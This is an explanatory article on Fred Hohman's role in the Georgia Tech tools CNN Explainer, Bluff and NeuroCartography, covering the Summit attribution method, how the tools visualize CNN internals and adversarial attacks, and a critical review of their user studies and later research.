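# Fred Hohman's work on three Georgia Tech visualization tools: CNN Explainer, Bluff and NeuroCartography

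## Hohman's role and the method the tools build on

Fred Hohman researches human-computer interaction and machine learning, and designs interactive interfaces for understanding machine learning models. He received his doctorate from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 2020 and has worked at Apple since January 2021. At Georgia Tech he belonged to the Polo Club of Data Science, Duen Horng (Polo) Chau's research group, which combines data mining with human-computer interaction. He and colleagues there co-authored three tools that run in a web browser and deal with image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label.

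*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) is a teaching tool that lets beginners follow a picture through a classifier to its label. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) followed later that year. It is a tool for studying adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes to a picture that make a classifier return a wrong label, and it shows the difference these changes make inside the network. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups a classifier's internal units by the concept they detect and maps the groups.

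Hohman was a middle author on all three papers, but he led Summit, a 2019 system for summarizing what a classifier has learned. Bluff and NeuroCartography both adapt Summit's method, and his contribution to the tools is much easier to trace through that method than through the author lists.

### Networks, neurons and activation maps

These classifiers are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs, which pass an image through a stack of layers. In the convolutional layers, small grids of learned weights slide across the input, each producing a new grid of numbers called an activation map. The numbers are high where the input contains a certain pattern and low elsewhere. An edge detector, for instance, gives high numbers along edges. Other layers shrink the maps or set negative values to zero, and a last step turns the scores into one probability per class.

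The network learns these patterns during training by adjusting its weights to fit a large collection of labelled images. According to Wang and colleagues, early layers extract simple features such as edges, and later layers extract more complex features such as car headlights.

In these papers, a "neuron" is one output channel of a layer. It applies a single pattern detector across the whole image and outputs one activation map, whereas the textbook neuron outputs a single number.

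*Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019), Bluff and NeuroCartography all examine the same CNN, InceptionV1. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. On ImageNet, its top-5 accuracy, or how often the right class is among its five best guesses, is 89.5%. InceptionV1 consists of modules of parallel convolutional layers, and interpretability researchers usually look at the output of nine of these modules, from mixed3a near the input to mixed5b near the end.

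To find out what a neuron detects, researchers use an algorithm to generate an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible, called a feature visualization. They view it alongside patches of real photographs that also activate the neuron strongly. A label such as "fish scale detector" is a person's interpretation of these images.

### How Summit summarizes a class

Hohman came to the problem through a 2018 survey of visualization for deep learning, written with Minsuk Kahng, Robert Pienta and Chau and organized around six questions: why, who, what, how, when and where. Under "who" it covered model developers, model users and non-experts, and Wang and colleagues later cited it for the observation that very few systems serve non-experts. Summit grew out of a different gap. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability*, Hohman (2020)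 recalls that existing work mostly explained single images or single neurons. An explanation of why the network labelled one photograph a fish may reveal little about how it handles that kind of fish in general, so Summit summarizes a whole class at once.

For an ImageNet class such as tench, a yellow-brown fish, Summit runs the class's images through InceptionV1 and keeps only the highest value in each neuron's activation map for each image. Hohman and colleagues chose the maximum over the average because it indicates how strongly a concept is present, while an average would dampen a strong response to one small part of the image.

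For each image, Summit then divides each neuron's value by the total for its layer and gives a point to each of the neurons with the largest shares, as long as their combined share doesn't exceed 3%. If the three largest shares are 1.6%, 1.1% and 0.7%, the first two neurons get a point each because their shares add up to 2.7%, but the third gets none because it would bring the total to 3.4%. Summit doesn't give points to a fixed number of neurons because that would include weak ones when one neuron dominates and leave out most of the responding neurons when many respond about equally. A neuron's importance for tench is the number of tench images in which it got a point.

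This gives a list of important neurons in each layer, with no indication of how they are connected. For that, Summit uses the fact that a neuron's activation map (before any negative values go to zero) is a sum of contributions from the neurons one layer earlier:

$$Y_j = \sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

Here $X_i$ is the activation map of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer, $K_i^{(j)}$ is the slice of neuron $j$'s weights that applies to it, and $*$ is the sliding operation described above. Each term of the sum is a grid, and Summit takes its highest value as the influence of $i$ on $j$ for that image. It records the five most influential inputs to every neuron and again counts over all the images in the class. A fixed number was acceptable here because a few connections dominated the influence scores less often than a few neurons dominated the activations.

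The two sets of counts define a graph with a few thousand neurons and a few hundred thousand connections, far too many to look at. Summit reduces the graph with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm best known for ranking web pages. It scores neurons by how often a random walker would visit them. The walker moves from neuron to neuron, choosing heavily weighted connections more often, and occasionally jumps back to a starting point. In Summit, the influence counts are the connection weights, and the importance counts determine where the walker restarts. Hohman and colleagues rescale the importance counts layer by layer because the first and last layers have neighbours on only one side and would otherwise score too low. After 100 rounds, Summit keeps the highest-scoring neurons in each layer until they account for 7.5% of that layer's total score.

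The result is an "attribution graph", a picture of the class with low-level features at the bottom, high-level ones at the top and the strongest connections drawn between them. The PageRank step takes about 30 seconds per class. Hohman and colleagues produced the graphs for all 1,000 classes in under a day on a workstation with eight graphics processors.

### What the method found, and how far to trust it

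In the first layers of the tench graph, Hohman and colleagues found no fish or water detectors but many for fingers, hands and people. The first fish and scale detectors appeared in a middle layer, mixed4d, and these responded only to the body of the fish, not to an eye, face or fin. The team checked the training images of tench and found that most showed a person holding the fish. They then examined the graph for lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage handling, and found no people detectors.

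The lionfish comparison makes this a better finding than most of its kind, because the team had a guess about the cause and looked at a case where that cause was missing. Still, the counts only show which neurons respond strongly and pass on a strong signal, and a neuron could do both without making much difference to the final label. It seems fair to say that InceptionV1 associates hands with tench. The direct test of whether it depends on the hands would be to disable the hand detectors and see how many tench photographs it still labels correctly.

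Summit's scores can be misleading. Five neurons in the two earliest of the nine layers scored highly whatever the image showed, and one of them was responding to the frame of the picture. Hohman and colleagues removed all five and recomputed every graph, because these neurons had wrongly appeared as important features in many classes. They found the neurons by inspection, and Summit has no automatic way to measure whether a neuron's feature is meaningful. They also chose the thresholds of 3%, five connections and 7.5% by eye, though they report that different settings made little difference once the number of images was large.

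Bluff uses much of this method. Das and colleagues say that Summit inspired their scores for importance and influence, and they keep the highest value of an activation map as a neuron's response to an image. Unlike Summit, they take medians over images instead of counts, because they compare sets of images of different sizes. The layout also resembles Summit's, with mixed5b in the top row and feature visualizations beside real image patches. NeuroCartography extends the idea from single neurons to groups of neurons, and Chau, in an overview of his group's research, lists it with Summit under "scalable visual attribution". CNN Explainer is the exception, and Wang and colleagues mention Summit as an example of a tool for experts, who were not their intended audience.

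Haekyu Park, Summit's second author, later shared the lead on Bluff and led NeuroCartography. The method is Hohman's clearest technical link to the later tools, but Park could just as well have brought it to them.

### Who did what

Hohman is sixth of eight authors on CNN Explainer, fourth of seven on Bluff and sixth of seven on NeuroCartography. By convention in computer science, the first author did most of the work and the last supervised it, so the middle positions are hard to interpret. Bluff has only a note that Nilaksh Das and Park contributed equally. The author notes on CNN Explainer and NeuroCartography list affiliations but not who did what. The NeuroCartography note lists Hohman as being at Apple by then.

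Hohman's CV gives some indirect evidence of his role. It lists two CNN Explainer authors, Robert Turko and Omar Shaikh, as undergraduates he mentored on visualization for machine learning education from autumn 2019 to autumn 2020. It also lists Robert Firstman, a co-author of Bluff, for work on deep learning interpretability between autumn 2019 and spring 2020. The topics and dates match the papers, so he probably helped to guide the students' part in them. His thesis acknowledgements single out three other undergraduates, which is not evidence for or against the mentoring. *CNN 101* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a short paper on the same subject as CNN Explainer and with the same eight authors, was published in January 2020, so Hohman was also on the team early.

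Hohman held a NASA Space Technology Research Fellowship from 2018 to 2021, worth $80,000 a year, for a project on understanding neural networks "through attribution and interactive experimentation". CNN Explainer and Bluff both acknowledge funding from that NASA programme, presumably through his fellowship.

Hohman does not claim ownership of the three tools. In his thesis, he describes himself as principal author of the research it includes, credits years of collaboration with Chau and others, and lists the publications it draws on, none of which is for these tools. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Fred Hohman* (2020) dates the defence to 5 October, when CNN Explainer had been public for about six months and Bluff for a few weeks. Timing therefore explains only the absence of NeuroCartography, which came out the following year. More likely, the tools were left out because they were other people's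 projects. Zijie Wang, CNN Explainer's first author, counts it among the results of his thesis, *Democratizing Human-Centered AI with Visual Explanation and Interactive Guidance* (2024).

### The aims behind the work

Hohman's thesis shows where the tools fit into his broader aim, which he describes in the abstract as making machine learning interpretable "at scale and for everyone". The abstract names three systems, Summit, Gamut and TeleGam. Hohman built the Gamut interface at Microsoft Research to study how data scientists understand a simpler kind of model, one that adds up a separate curve for each input. TeleGam adds written explanations to the charts. To make machine learning interpretable for "everyone", he turned to interactive articles, web pages that mix text with graphics the reader can manipulate. CNN Explainer takes a similar approach by pairing its visualization with a tutorial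 article, although the thesis doesn't include it.

The thesis's future directions include a short section on adversarial attacks. Some attacks change an image too slightly for the eye to detect but still fool a classifier completely. Hohman suggests that interpretability tools could help explain how an attack works and eventually point to defences, which is very nearly a description of Bluff. He had already worked on defences with Das and Chau as a co-author of Shield, a 2018 method that uses JPEG compression to remove an attacker's changes.

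In another of his future directions, Hohman observes that most researchers who build visualization tools for machine learning consult experts beforehand, then demonstrate the finished tool with example scenarios when they should be evaluating it. Summit fits this description. Its team showed it to researchers in industry and government laboratories and planned long-term studies of its use, but the team made the findings in the paper themselves.

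At Apple, Hohman has continued to build tools for people who develop models. He co-authored *Symphony* (Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022), which describes a system for assembling interfaces for this work. The researchers designed the system with ten teams and deployed it on three production projects, where it exposed duplicated data and blind spots in models. Wang was his intern there in the summer of 2022 and worked on tools for machine translation.

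## How CNN Explainer teaches image classification

Before building CNN Explainer, Wang and colleagues asked people who had taught or studied CNNs what makes the networks hard to learn. They interviewed four instructors at a large university for about half an hour each, then used the answers to write an online survey for people who had already learned about CNNs. Of the 43 respondents, 19 met the criteria, including ten doctoral students and one faculty member, so the survey mostly records what successful learners remember finding difficult.

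Many respondents named the calculations inside the layers as the hardest part, and many also struggled to connect those calculations with the structure of the whole network. A student may know how to multiply a small grid of weights by a patch of an image without knowing where the result goes next. Existing teaching tools tended to cover either the structure or the calculations. Adam Harley's 3D visualization showed the layers and their connections, while Andrej Karpathy's browser demo focused on the arithmetic.

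CNN Explainer shows one small network at three levels of detail and lets the learner move between them. Wang and colleagues first tried this design in a prototype, CNN 101.

### One image through Tiny VGG

CNN Explainer uses Tiny VGG, a smaller version of the well-known image classifier VGGNet. Wang and colleagues trained it on ten everyday classes, including pizza, koala, school bus and espresso. It takes a 64×64-pixel colour image and labels 70.8% of its validation images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. That accuracy is modest, but the network is small enough for a learner to see all of it on one screen. Each of its layers has ten neurons, whereas InceptionV1 has a few thousand neurons in total.

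The tool opens with the Overview, which shows every neuron's activation map as a small heatmap, layer by layer. Blue means positive, red negative and white zero. Hovering over a map shows lines to its inputs. A neuron in a convolutional layer has a line to every map in the previous layer, while a neuron in most other layers has a line to only one.

Clicking on a convolutional neuron opens the Elastic Explanation View. Distant layers fade, and a 3×3 grid of weights, called a kernel, slides across each input to the neuron. In the first layer, the inputs are the image's red, green and blue channels, so the neuron has three kernels and produces three intermediate grids. Another click opens the Interactive Formula View, where the learner moves the 3×3 window by hand and sees the multiplication written out with the pixel values and weights.

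For one position of the window, the neuron's output is

$$y = b + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_{k,i}\,x_{k,i}$$

Here $x_{k,i}$ are the nine pixel values under the window in channel $k$, $w_{k,i}$ are the matching kernel weights, and $b$ is the neuron's bias, a constant that the network learns along with the weights. Summit scores influence by splitting up this same sum, without the bias.

Suppose the nine products add up to 0.4 in the red channel, −0.1 in the green and 0.2 in the blue, and the bias is 0.05. The output is 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.55. The window moves by one pixel and the neuron repeats the calculation, until it has filled a 62×62 activation map. The map is slightly smaller than the image because the window can't extend past the image's edge.

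A ReLU layer then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone, so the 0.55 stays the same. If the bias had been −0.6, the sum would have been −0.1 and ReLU would have turned it into 0. In the Overview, red disappears from the heatmaps after this layer.

A second convolution and ReLU shrink the maps to 60×60. Then a max pooling layer divides each map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest number in each, so a block containing 0.55, 0, 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.55. This leaves a quarter as many numbers but discards the position of the largest one within each block. The second half of Tiny VGG repeats the sequence and ends with ten maps of 13×13.

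To turn the maps into class scores, the network first "flattens" them, reading them out row by row into a single list of 13 × 13 × 10 = 1,690 numbers. Each class has its own weight for every number in the list, and the weighted sum, plus a bias, is the class's score, or logit. In the CNN 101 paper, Wang and colleagues point out that the diagrams in most tutorials skip flattening. This omission is odd because the layer sizes imply that about 85% of the numbers Tiny VGG learns are the weights that connect this list to the classes. CNN Explainer draws each item in the list as a short line in the colour of its source pixel, and colours the connections by weight.

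Finally, a function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes instead of ten and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total of 11.11 gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so Tiny VGG cannot indicate that an image belongs to none of its classes. For example, when one student uploaded a photo of himself during testing, the network classified it as espresso.

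Additions since CNN 101 include image uploads, the softmax view and a small widget for changing the settings of a convolution, such as the size of the kernel and the number of pixels it moves at each step. Some combinations don't work. For example, a kernel two pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time can't cover a five-pixel row exactly. The widget is in the tutorial article, below the visualization. Clicking a layer's name takes the reader to the matching part of the article.

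### Why it runs in the browser

CNN Explainer downloads the trained network to the visitor's browser, which does all the calculations using TensorFlow.js, a machine learning library for web pages. Visitors need no installation, programming or special hardware, and a lecturer can give the address to a large class without overloading a server. Deep learning software usually runs on servers with powerful graphics processors. A teaching tool built that way would cost more to run as its audience grew, because a server would have to process every visitor's image.

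It also means that the heatmaps show real calculations on the learner's own image, while a textbook diagram can only show an example prepared in advance. The drawback is that the network has to be small.

### What 16 students made of it

Wang and colleagues tested the tool by watching 16 students use it, one at a time, in video calls of about 50 minutes. Seven were doctoral students, seven were master's students and two were undergraduates. All were interested in learning about CNNs, and on average they rated their knowledge of them at 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 5. Each student got a five-minute overview of CNNs and a three-minute tutorial on the tool, then explored it freely while thinking aloud.

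Afterwards the students rated the tool on a seven-point scale, and every average was above 6 except the one for "easy to understand". In slides for a later talk, Wang gives averages of 5.94 for "easy to understand", 6.37 for "helped me to learn" and 6.88 for "enjoyable to use".

Nine of the 16 participants praised the transitions between the overview and the mathematics. One student was at first confused by the Elastic Explanation View, but after reading the on-screen notes he correctly explained that the network runs a convolution on each input and then adds up the results. The survey respondents had struggled with this link between arithmetic and structure.

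The animations got the highest rating of any feature. The sliding kernel caught students' attention at once, but they reported understanding convolution only after reading the notes or opening the formula view. Some then went back to the animation and found that it made sense. Wang and colleagues suspect that the animation helps people check an idea they have already formed, and they acknowledge that testing this would take a controlled experiment.

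Several students used the tool to test predictions. One expected a photograph of a red pepper to produce high values in the red input channel, loaded one and found that it did. Another searched online for difficult images and tried a pizza topped with bell peppers. The network gave bell pepper a probability of 0.71 and ladybug 0.2, and he guessed that a red dot in the picture caused the ladybug score. Tests like the one with the red pepper are better evidence of understanding than the ratings are, because the student made a prediction that could have been wrong.

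Students who knew less about CNNs needed more help to get started. One said there was too much information and he hadn't known where to click, and he suggested a step-by-step tutorial for new users. Others learned what each layer computes but not what it is for. One asked why the network needs ReLU, and another asked why pooling keeps the largest value and not the smallest.

The tutorial article briefly explains that ReLU makes the network non-linear. Without it, a stack of convolutions would amount to one weighted sum, which a single layer could compute. But learners can't see this in CNN Explainer. Wang and colleagues suggest letting users swap ReLU for a linear function and watch the predictions change.

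A larger omission is training, the process that sets the network's weights. The tool shows learners the weights in use but leaves out backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the network's errors. Wang and colleagues found interest in this subject both in their preliminary research and among the 16 students, and they planned to cover it in future work.

The study is useful for seeing where people get stuck, but it is weak evidence of learning because it had no comparison group and did not test what the students knew before or after. The students were volunteers who already wanted to learn the subject, and some of what they learned may have come from the introduction or from questions they were free to ask the researchers.

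### Reception

CNN Explainer came out on 1 May 2020. By the end of October it had almost 5,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. It also had about 300 visitors a day, from more than 80 countries, according to Georgia Tech's *Why is This New Deep Learning Visualization Going Viral?*. Instructors at Georgia Tech, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo were using it in their courses. One of them, Dhruv Batra, described using such visualizations to supplement the formal mathematics in his deep learning class.

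Georgia Tech's *Thesis on Human-Centered AI Earns Honors from International Computing Organization* (2025) reports more than 436,000 visitors in total. RepoMind's *poloclub / cnn-explainer*, a page on a code-indexing site, lists 8,871 stars as of early 2026. More than half of the stars therefore date from the first six months. People were still finding the tool long after Wang and colleagues had stopped working on the code, which, as of April 2025, they had last updated in October 2023. These figures are good evidence of interest, but the visitor count doesn't show how long people stayed.

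AI4K12's *Digit recognition*, part of a collection of resources for teaching AI in schools, includes CNN Explainer among its demos. In *GNN 101*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) present a similar tool for graph neural networks, which work on data such as molecules and social networks. They credit CNN Explainer with inspiring the tool's levels of detail, and they introduced the tool in courses at three universities.

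### Does it help people learn?

In the CNN 101 paper, Wang and colleagues proposed to test their tool by randomly assigning undergraduates to use either it or conventional materials, such as textbooks and lecture videos, and quizzing them before and after. The CNN Explainer paper instead reports the observational study and leaves quantitative evaluation for later.

There was good reason to want the test, because computer scientists have used animations to teach algorithms for decades with mixed results. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 24 experiments which found that how students engage with a visualization matters more than what it shows. Students who only watched did not learn significantly more than students who used conventional materials. CNN Explainer lets learners interact with it in many ways but doesn't require them to.

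The experiment closest to the planned one came six years later and tested Transformer Explainer, a different tool from the same research group. It runs GPT-2, an early language model, in the browser and, like CNN Explainer, lets users move between an overview and the mathematics. Wang, Kahng and Chau worked on both tools, but Hohman was not an author of the later one. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people who knew little about generative AI to use the tool, read a popular blog post or watch a popular video series. After up to 45 minutes of study, the participants took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions.

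The final sample was 90 people, 30 in each group. Those who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven, and did significantly better than both the blog group and the video group (p = 0.021 for each). The tests were one-sided, so they could only detect an advantage for the tool, and two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The p-values also don't measure the size of the advantage, and any estimate of it would be rough with seven questions and 30 people per group.

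Cho and colleagues also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, for reasons such as failing simple questions about their assigned material or spending too little time on it. Excluding inattentive people is sensible, but doing it after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, particularly when each group has to pass different questions. The quiz came right after the session, so it did not measure what people remembered a week later.

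Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a satisfaction survey. People in the video group rated their own understanding about as highly as people who used the tool, but did worse on the quiz. The 16 students who gave CNN Explainer 6.37 for helping them to learn may well have been right, but this finding shows why their ratings aren't enough to establish it.

The quiz result is indirect evidence for CNN Explainer. Transformer Explainer teaches a different subject, and it differs in at least one important way, by including a guided tour of 20 short steps. Cho and colleagues added the tour after some participants in an earlier study didn't know what to look at first, and participants in the final study rated it the most helpful feature. The confused beginner had asked for a step-by-step tutorial like this in CNN Explainer. Much of Transformer Explainer's advantage may have come from the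 tour.

More interaction isn't always better, either. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. The participants preferred labels that appeared on hovering to a static explanation. Half found it overwhelming to edit the bird and watch the explanation change, although six used the edits to clear up a misunderstanding. The comparison with CNN Explainer is loose because the study tested explanations of single predictions, not lessons, but CNN Explainer's users face a similar problem when they change the image and every heatmap changes at once.

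Only one later study covered here tested CNN Explainer itself with users, and its results were less favorable. In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared their own tool, which animates the training of a simple network, with six others, including CNN Explainer and Transformer Explainer. Thirty-one graduate students who had already studied neural networks tried all seven in random order. On a standard usability questionnaire, where scores above 68 are better than average, CNN Explainer scored 65.48, compared with 80.97 for NeuroViz and 77.82 for TensorFlow Playground, an older tool for experimenting with small networks.

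Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that the gap between NeuroViz and CNN Explainer narrowly missed statistical significance. But they corrected for the number of comparisons twice, by raising the p-values and by lowering the threshold. With a single correction, the gap is significant (p = 0.0098). CNN Explainer did better when the students ranked five of the tools by how clear their explanations were, tying with NeuroViz just behind TensorFlow Playground.

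The students had only five to seven minutes with each tool, about as long as the introduction Wang and colleagues gave before their own study began. Sharma and Rawassizadeh acknowledge that this may have disadvantaged tools that take longer to learn. They were also comparing their own tool with its competitors, and they collected ratings and opinions but did not measure what the students had learned.

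## How Bluff traces adversarial attacks through a network

CNN Explainer shows how a small network processes an ordinary picture, while Bluff shows how a much larger one, InceptionV1, processes pictures altered to get a wrong label. In the best-known example, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) confidently labelled it a gibbon (You, Tse and Zhao, *Panda or not Panda?*, 2023). The altered picture still looks like a panda to a person, so comparing the two pictures doesn't explain the error. Bluff compares the activity they produce inside the network.

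### The attack

Das and colleagues study targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Given a picture $x$ with the true label $y$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

$$\mathcal{M}(x+\delta)=t,\qquad t\neq y,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the network and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The size of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The attack strength, $\varepsilon$, is the limit on that size.

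Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the change in small steps. It needs access to the network's weights, because at each step it calculates which slight adjustment to the pixels would most increase the target label's probability. It makes that adjustment and, if the total change exceeds $\varepsilon$, scales it down to $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and PGD has changed two pixel values by 0.6 and 0.8. The size of the change is $\sqrt{0.36+0.64}=1$, so PGD halves both changes, to 0.3 and 0.4, before the next step. Bluff covers ten attack strengths, with $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5.

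An earlier prototype, *Massif* (2020), used the Fast Gradient Method, which takes one step instead of PGD's many. Massif sorted neurons into those the attack suppressed, those it emphasized and those active with or without it. Bluff also uses ordinary pictures of the target class, so a user can check whether an attacked panda picture activates the same neurons as a real armadillo picture.

### How Bluff scores neurons and connections

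For each pair of classes, Bluff uses ordinary pictures of the original class, ordinary pictures of the target class and, at each attack strength, the attacked pictures that fooled the network. A single class can have more than 900 attacked pictures.

Like Summit, Bluff starts from each neuron's highest activation on every picture. A neuron's importance for a set of pictures is the median of those values. Its excitation is its importance for the attacked pictures minus its importance for the ordinary ones. If the difference is negative, the attack has inhibited the neuron. For example, suppose a neuron's highest activations are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 9 on five ordinary panda pictures and 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 on five attacked ones. The medians are 2 and 6, so the excitation is 4. With averages, the difference would be only 2.2, because the single 9 raises the first figure to 3.4.

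Subtracting one median from another doesn't show how the value for each picture changed. The picture that gave 9 before the attack could be the one that gave 4 afterwards, and the excitation would still be 4.

For each connection, Bluff calculates influence on every picture as Summit does, then takes the median over the set.

Few neurons have high importance scores, so Bluff keeps only the ten most important neurons in each layer for the original class, the ten most important for the target class and the five most important for each attack strength. Das and colleagues computed the scores in advance, so the user's browser only has to display the results.

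### Reading the graph

The user picks an original class and a target class, and Bluff draws the important neurons layer by layer in four coloured groups: green for neurons important only for the original class, blue for only the target class, orange for both, and red for only the attacked pictures. Curved lines show the connections and are thicker where signals are stronger. The user can highlight the neurons and connections that the attack excited or inhibited most. Hovering over a neuron shows what it seems to detect and how its activation changes with attack strength.

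In one example, PGD makes the network label giant pandas as armadillos. Das and colleagues found that the attack excited a neuron for "brown bird", along with neurons in later layers for "scales", "bumps" and "mesh". They reason that an armadillo, with its small, round, brown body, has more in common with a brown bird than a panda does.

In another example, the attack makes the network mistake diamondback snakes for vine snakes. Some neurons for snake-like patterns are important for both classes, as one would expect. But the attack also excites several neurons that respond to blue things, such as blue birds, although vine snakes are green. Das and colleagues suggest that the blue neurons provide an alternative route to the neurons for "green leaves" and "green bumps", which normally help the network recognize a vine snake.

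These explanations are hard to test by looking at the graph, because almost any feature could fit one or the other. The brown bird is explained by its resemblance to the target, and the blue bird, which doesn't resemble the target, is explained as a detour. Das and colleagues propose blocking such alternative routes as a defence, which would also be a good test of whether the attack depends on them.

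### Do weak attacks work differently from strong ones?

Bluff's Compare Attacks mode draws each neuron as one rectangle inside another. The inner rectangle is coloured if the neuron belongs to the weaker attack's pathways, and the outer one is coloured if the neuron belongs to the stronger attack's.

Das and colleagues compared attack strengths of 0.1 and 0.5 on the snakes, looking at the 30% most activated neurons in each layer. The weaker attack had 28 red neurons and the stronger one had 9. The red neurons responded to features with no obvious link to snakes, including spider legs and car hoods. The weaker and stronger attacks had 42 and 16 red neurons for ambulances mislabelled as street signs, and 29 and 8 for pandas mislabelled as armadillos. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks work by "death by a thousand cuts", using many unrelated features to produce the wrong label.

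The idea is plausible, since a very faint change to an image can hardly add a convincing vine snake. But the counts don't establish it, for reasons beyond those in the published criticism of Bluff.

One problem is that the two attacks are measured on different pictures, because Bluff includes only the pictures on which each attack succeeded. An attack at strength 0.1 presumably fails on many pictures where an attack at 0.5 would succeed, and the pictures it does succeed on are probably unusual. For example, one might show a diamondback next to a car. The network's car-hood neurons would be active before the attack changed the picture, and Bluff could still colour them red because they matter little to either snake class as a whole. The weaker attack probably also has fewer pictures, which would make its medians less stable.

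The cutoffs also make the counts hard to interpret. With five neurons per layer and nine layers, Bluff keeps at most 45 neurons for any one attack strength, however many the attack affects. The red count is therefore the number of neurons on this short list that are on neither class's list. Suppose a spider-leg neuron has a median of 6 under the weak attack and ranks fifth in its layer. Under the strong attack its median rises to 7, but five vine-snake neurons have now reached 8, so the spider-leg neuron drops off the list and the red count falls.

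Finally, the finding has the same gap as Summit's finding about tench, because Das and colleagues didn't switch off any red neurons to see whether the network went back to the right label. A better experiment would use the same pictures at both strengths, compare each with its own unaltered version, include random noise of the same size as a control, and then disable the red neurons. The pattern appeared in all three pairs of classes, so it probably isn't specific to the snakes, but all three comparisons have the same weaknesses.

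### Later evidence on what attacks change

Research outside the group also supports the general picture that attacks excite some neurons and inhibit others. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) described attacks in these terms before Bluff did. *CIFS* (2021) examined the layer just before the output of ResNet-18, another CNN. Ordinary pictures strongly activated the channels that counted in favour of the prediction, while attacked pictures tended to amplify channels that counted against it.

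A more recent paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), offers a reason why unrelated features might matter. It starts from the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features have to overlap, and activating one also slightly activates others. Normally this interference is small, but an attacker can make it add up. If an attack raises 100 features by 0.1 each, and each overlaps with a target feature by 0.05, the target feature rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, even though each feature contributes only 0.005.

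Gorton and Lewis looked for this in a real network by training sparse autoencoders on ResNet18. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a layer's activity down into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the last stage of ResNet18, ordinary pictures activated 126 features on average and PGD pictures activated 351. In earlier stages, the increase was about 10% to 40%.

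This is better evidence than Bluff's counts that PGD spreads its effect over many features, because the number of active features could rise. It isn't evidence that weak attacks spread their effect more than strong ones, because Gorton and Lewis didn't compare strengths in this experiment. Also, a simpler one-step attack, which generally succeeds less often than PGD, activated only 128 features in the last stage. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change the amount of overlap in a real network, so they can't tell how much of its vulnerability the overlap explains.

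Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) went further in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* by predicting an attack's side effects. They used vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them together. They calculated from the final layer's weights how an attack from one class to another should affect all the other classes, then compared this with the effect of the actual pixel changes. One attack that changed the classification from truck to car also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score.

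The predictions worked best when the network had few dimensions in which to separate its classes. With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 in two dimensions but only 0.16 in ten. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other causes may matter more elsewhere.

They also varied the attack strength, so this is the later work closest to Bluff's comparison. When they allowed four times as much change per pixel, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.78 in the narrowest network but rose from 0.16 to 0.30 in the widest. Strength seems to affect an attack's side effects, but not in a consistent direction. These figures are for the scores of whole classes. The team's work on features in earlier layers is still preliminary, but it includes the control missing from Bluff, which is random noise. The noise left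 the network's accuracy at 98% on pictures where the attack had reduced it to zero.

Researchers have to intervene in the network to get evidence of cause. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) describes how to do this for typographic attacks, in which someone adds written words to a picture to change how a model labels it. The method finds the connections in a vision transformer that carry the attack, estimates how activity there differs between clean and attacked pictures, and removes that difference while the network runs. The same approach could show whether Bluff's red neurons help cause a misclassification, although visible words are a very different attack from PGD's faint noise.

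### Reception and follow-up

Published criticism of Bluff has mostly concerned its design. In *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that Bluff's method of extracting pathways is intricate and rests on assumptions about how CNNs behave. They also warn that randomness in the computation could make the interpretations unstable. The medians involve no randomness, so this concern applies more to how the attacked pictures are made and selected. Their own tool ranks every neuron in the last convolutional layer by vulnerability instead of extracting pathways. It measures vulnerability by perturbing neurons as well as pictures.

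Yuzhe You and colleagues, who built the teaching tool AdvEx, criticize Bluff for covering a single model and attack and for not showing an attack's effect on a whole dataset. The second criticism is only partly fair, since Bluff's medians can summarize hundreds of pictures. But users do need to know how often an attack succeeds at each strength, particularly when comparing weak attacks with strong ones. AdvEx shows accuracy before and after an attack and lets users compare models. Yuzhe You's team evaluated it with 12 beginners and 7 experts.

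Bluff has had no comparable evaluation. Das and colleagues report positive preliminary feedback from researchers, students and collaborators who tried it. They planned user studies, and they also planned to let users delete a neuron and watch the prediction change, which would have addressed the main weakness in their evidence. *Massif* had already proposed both.

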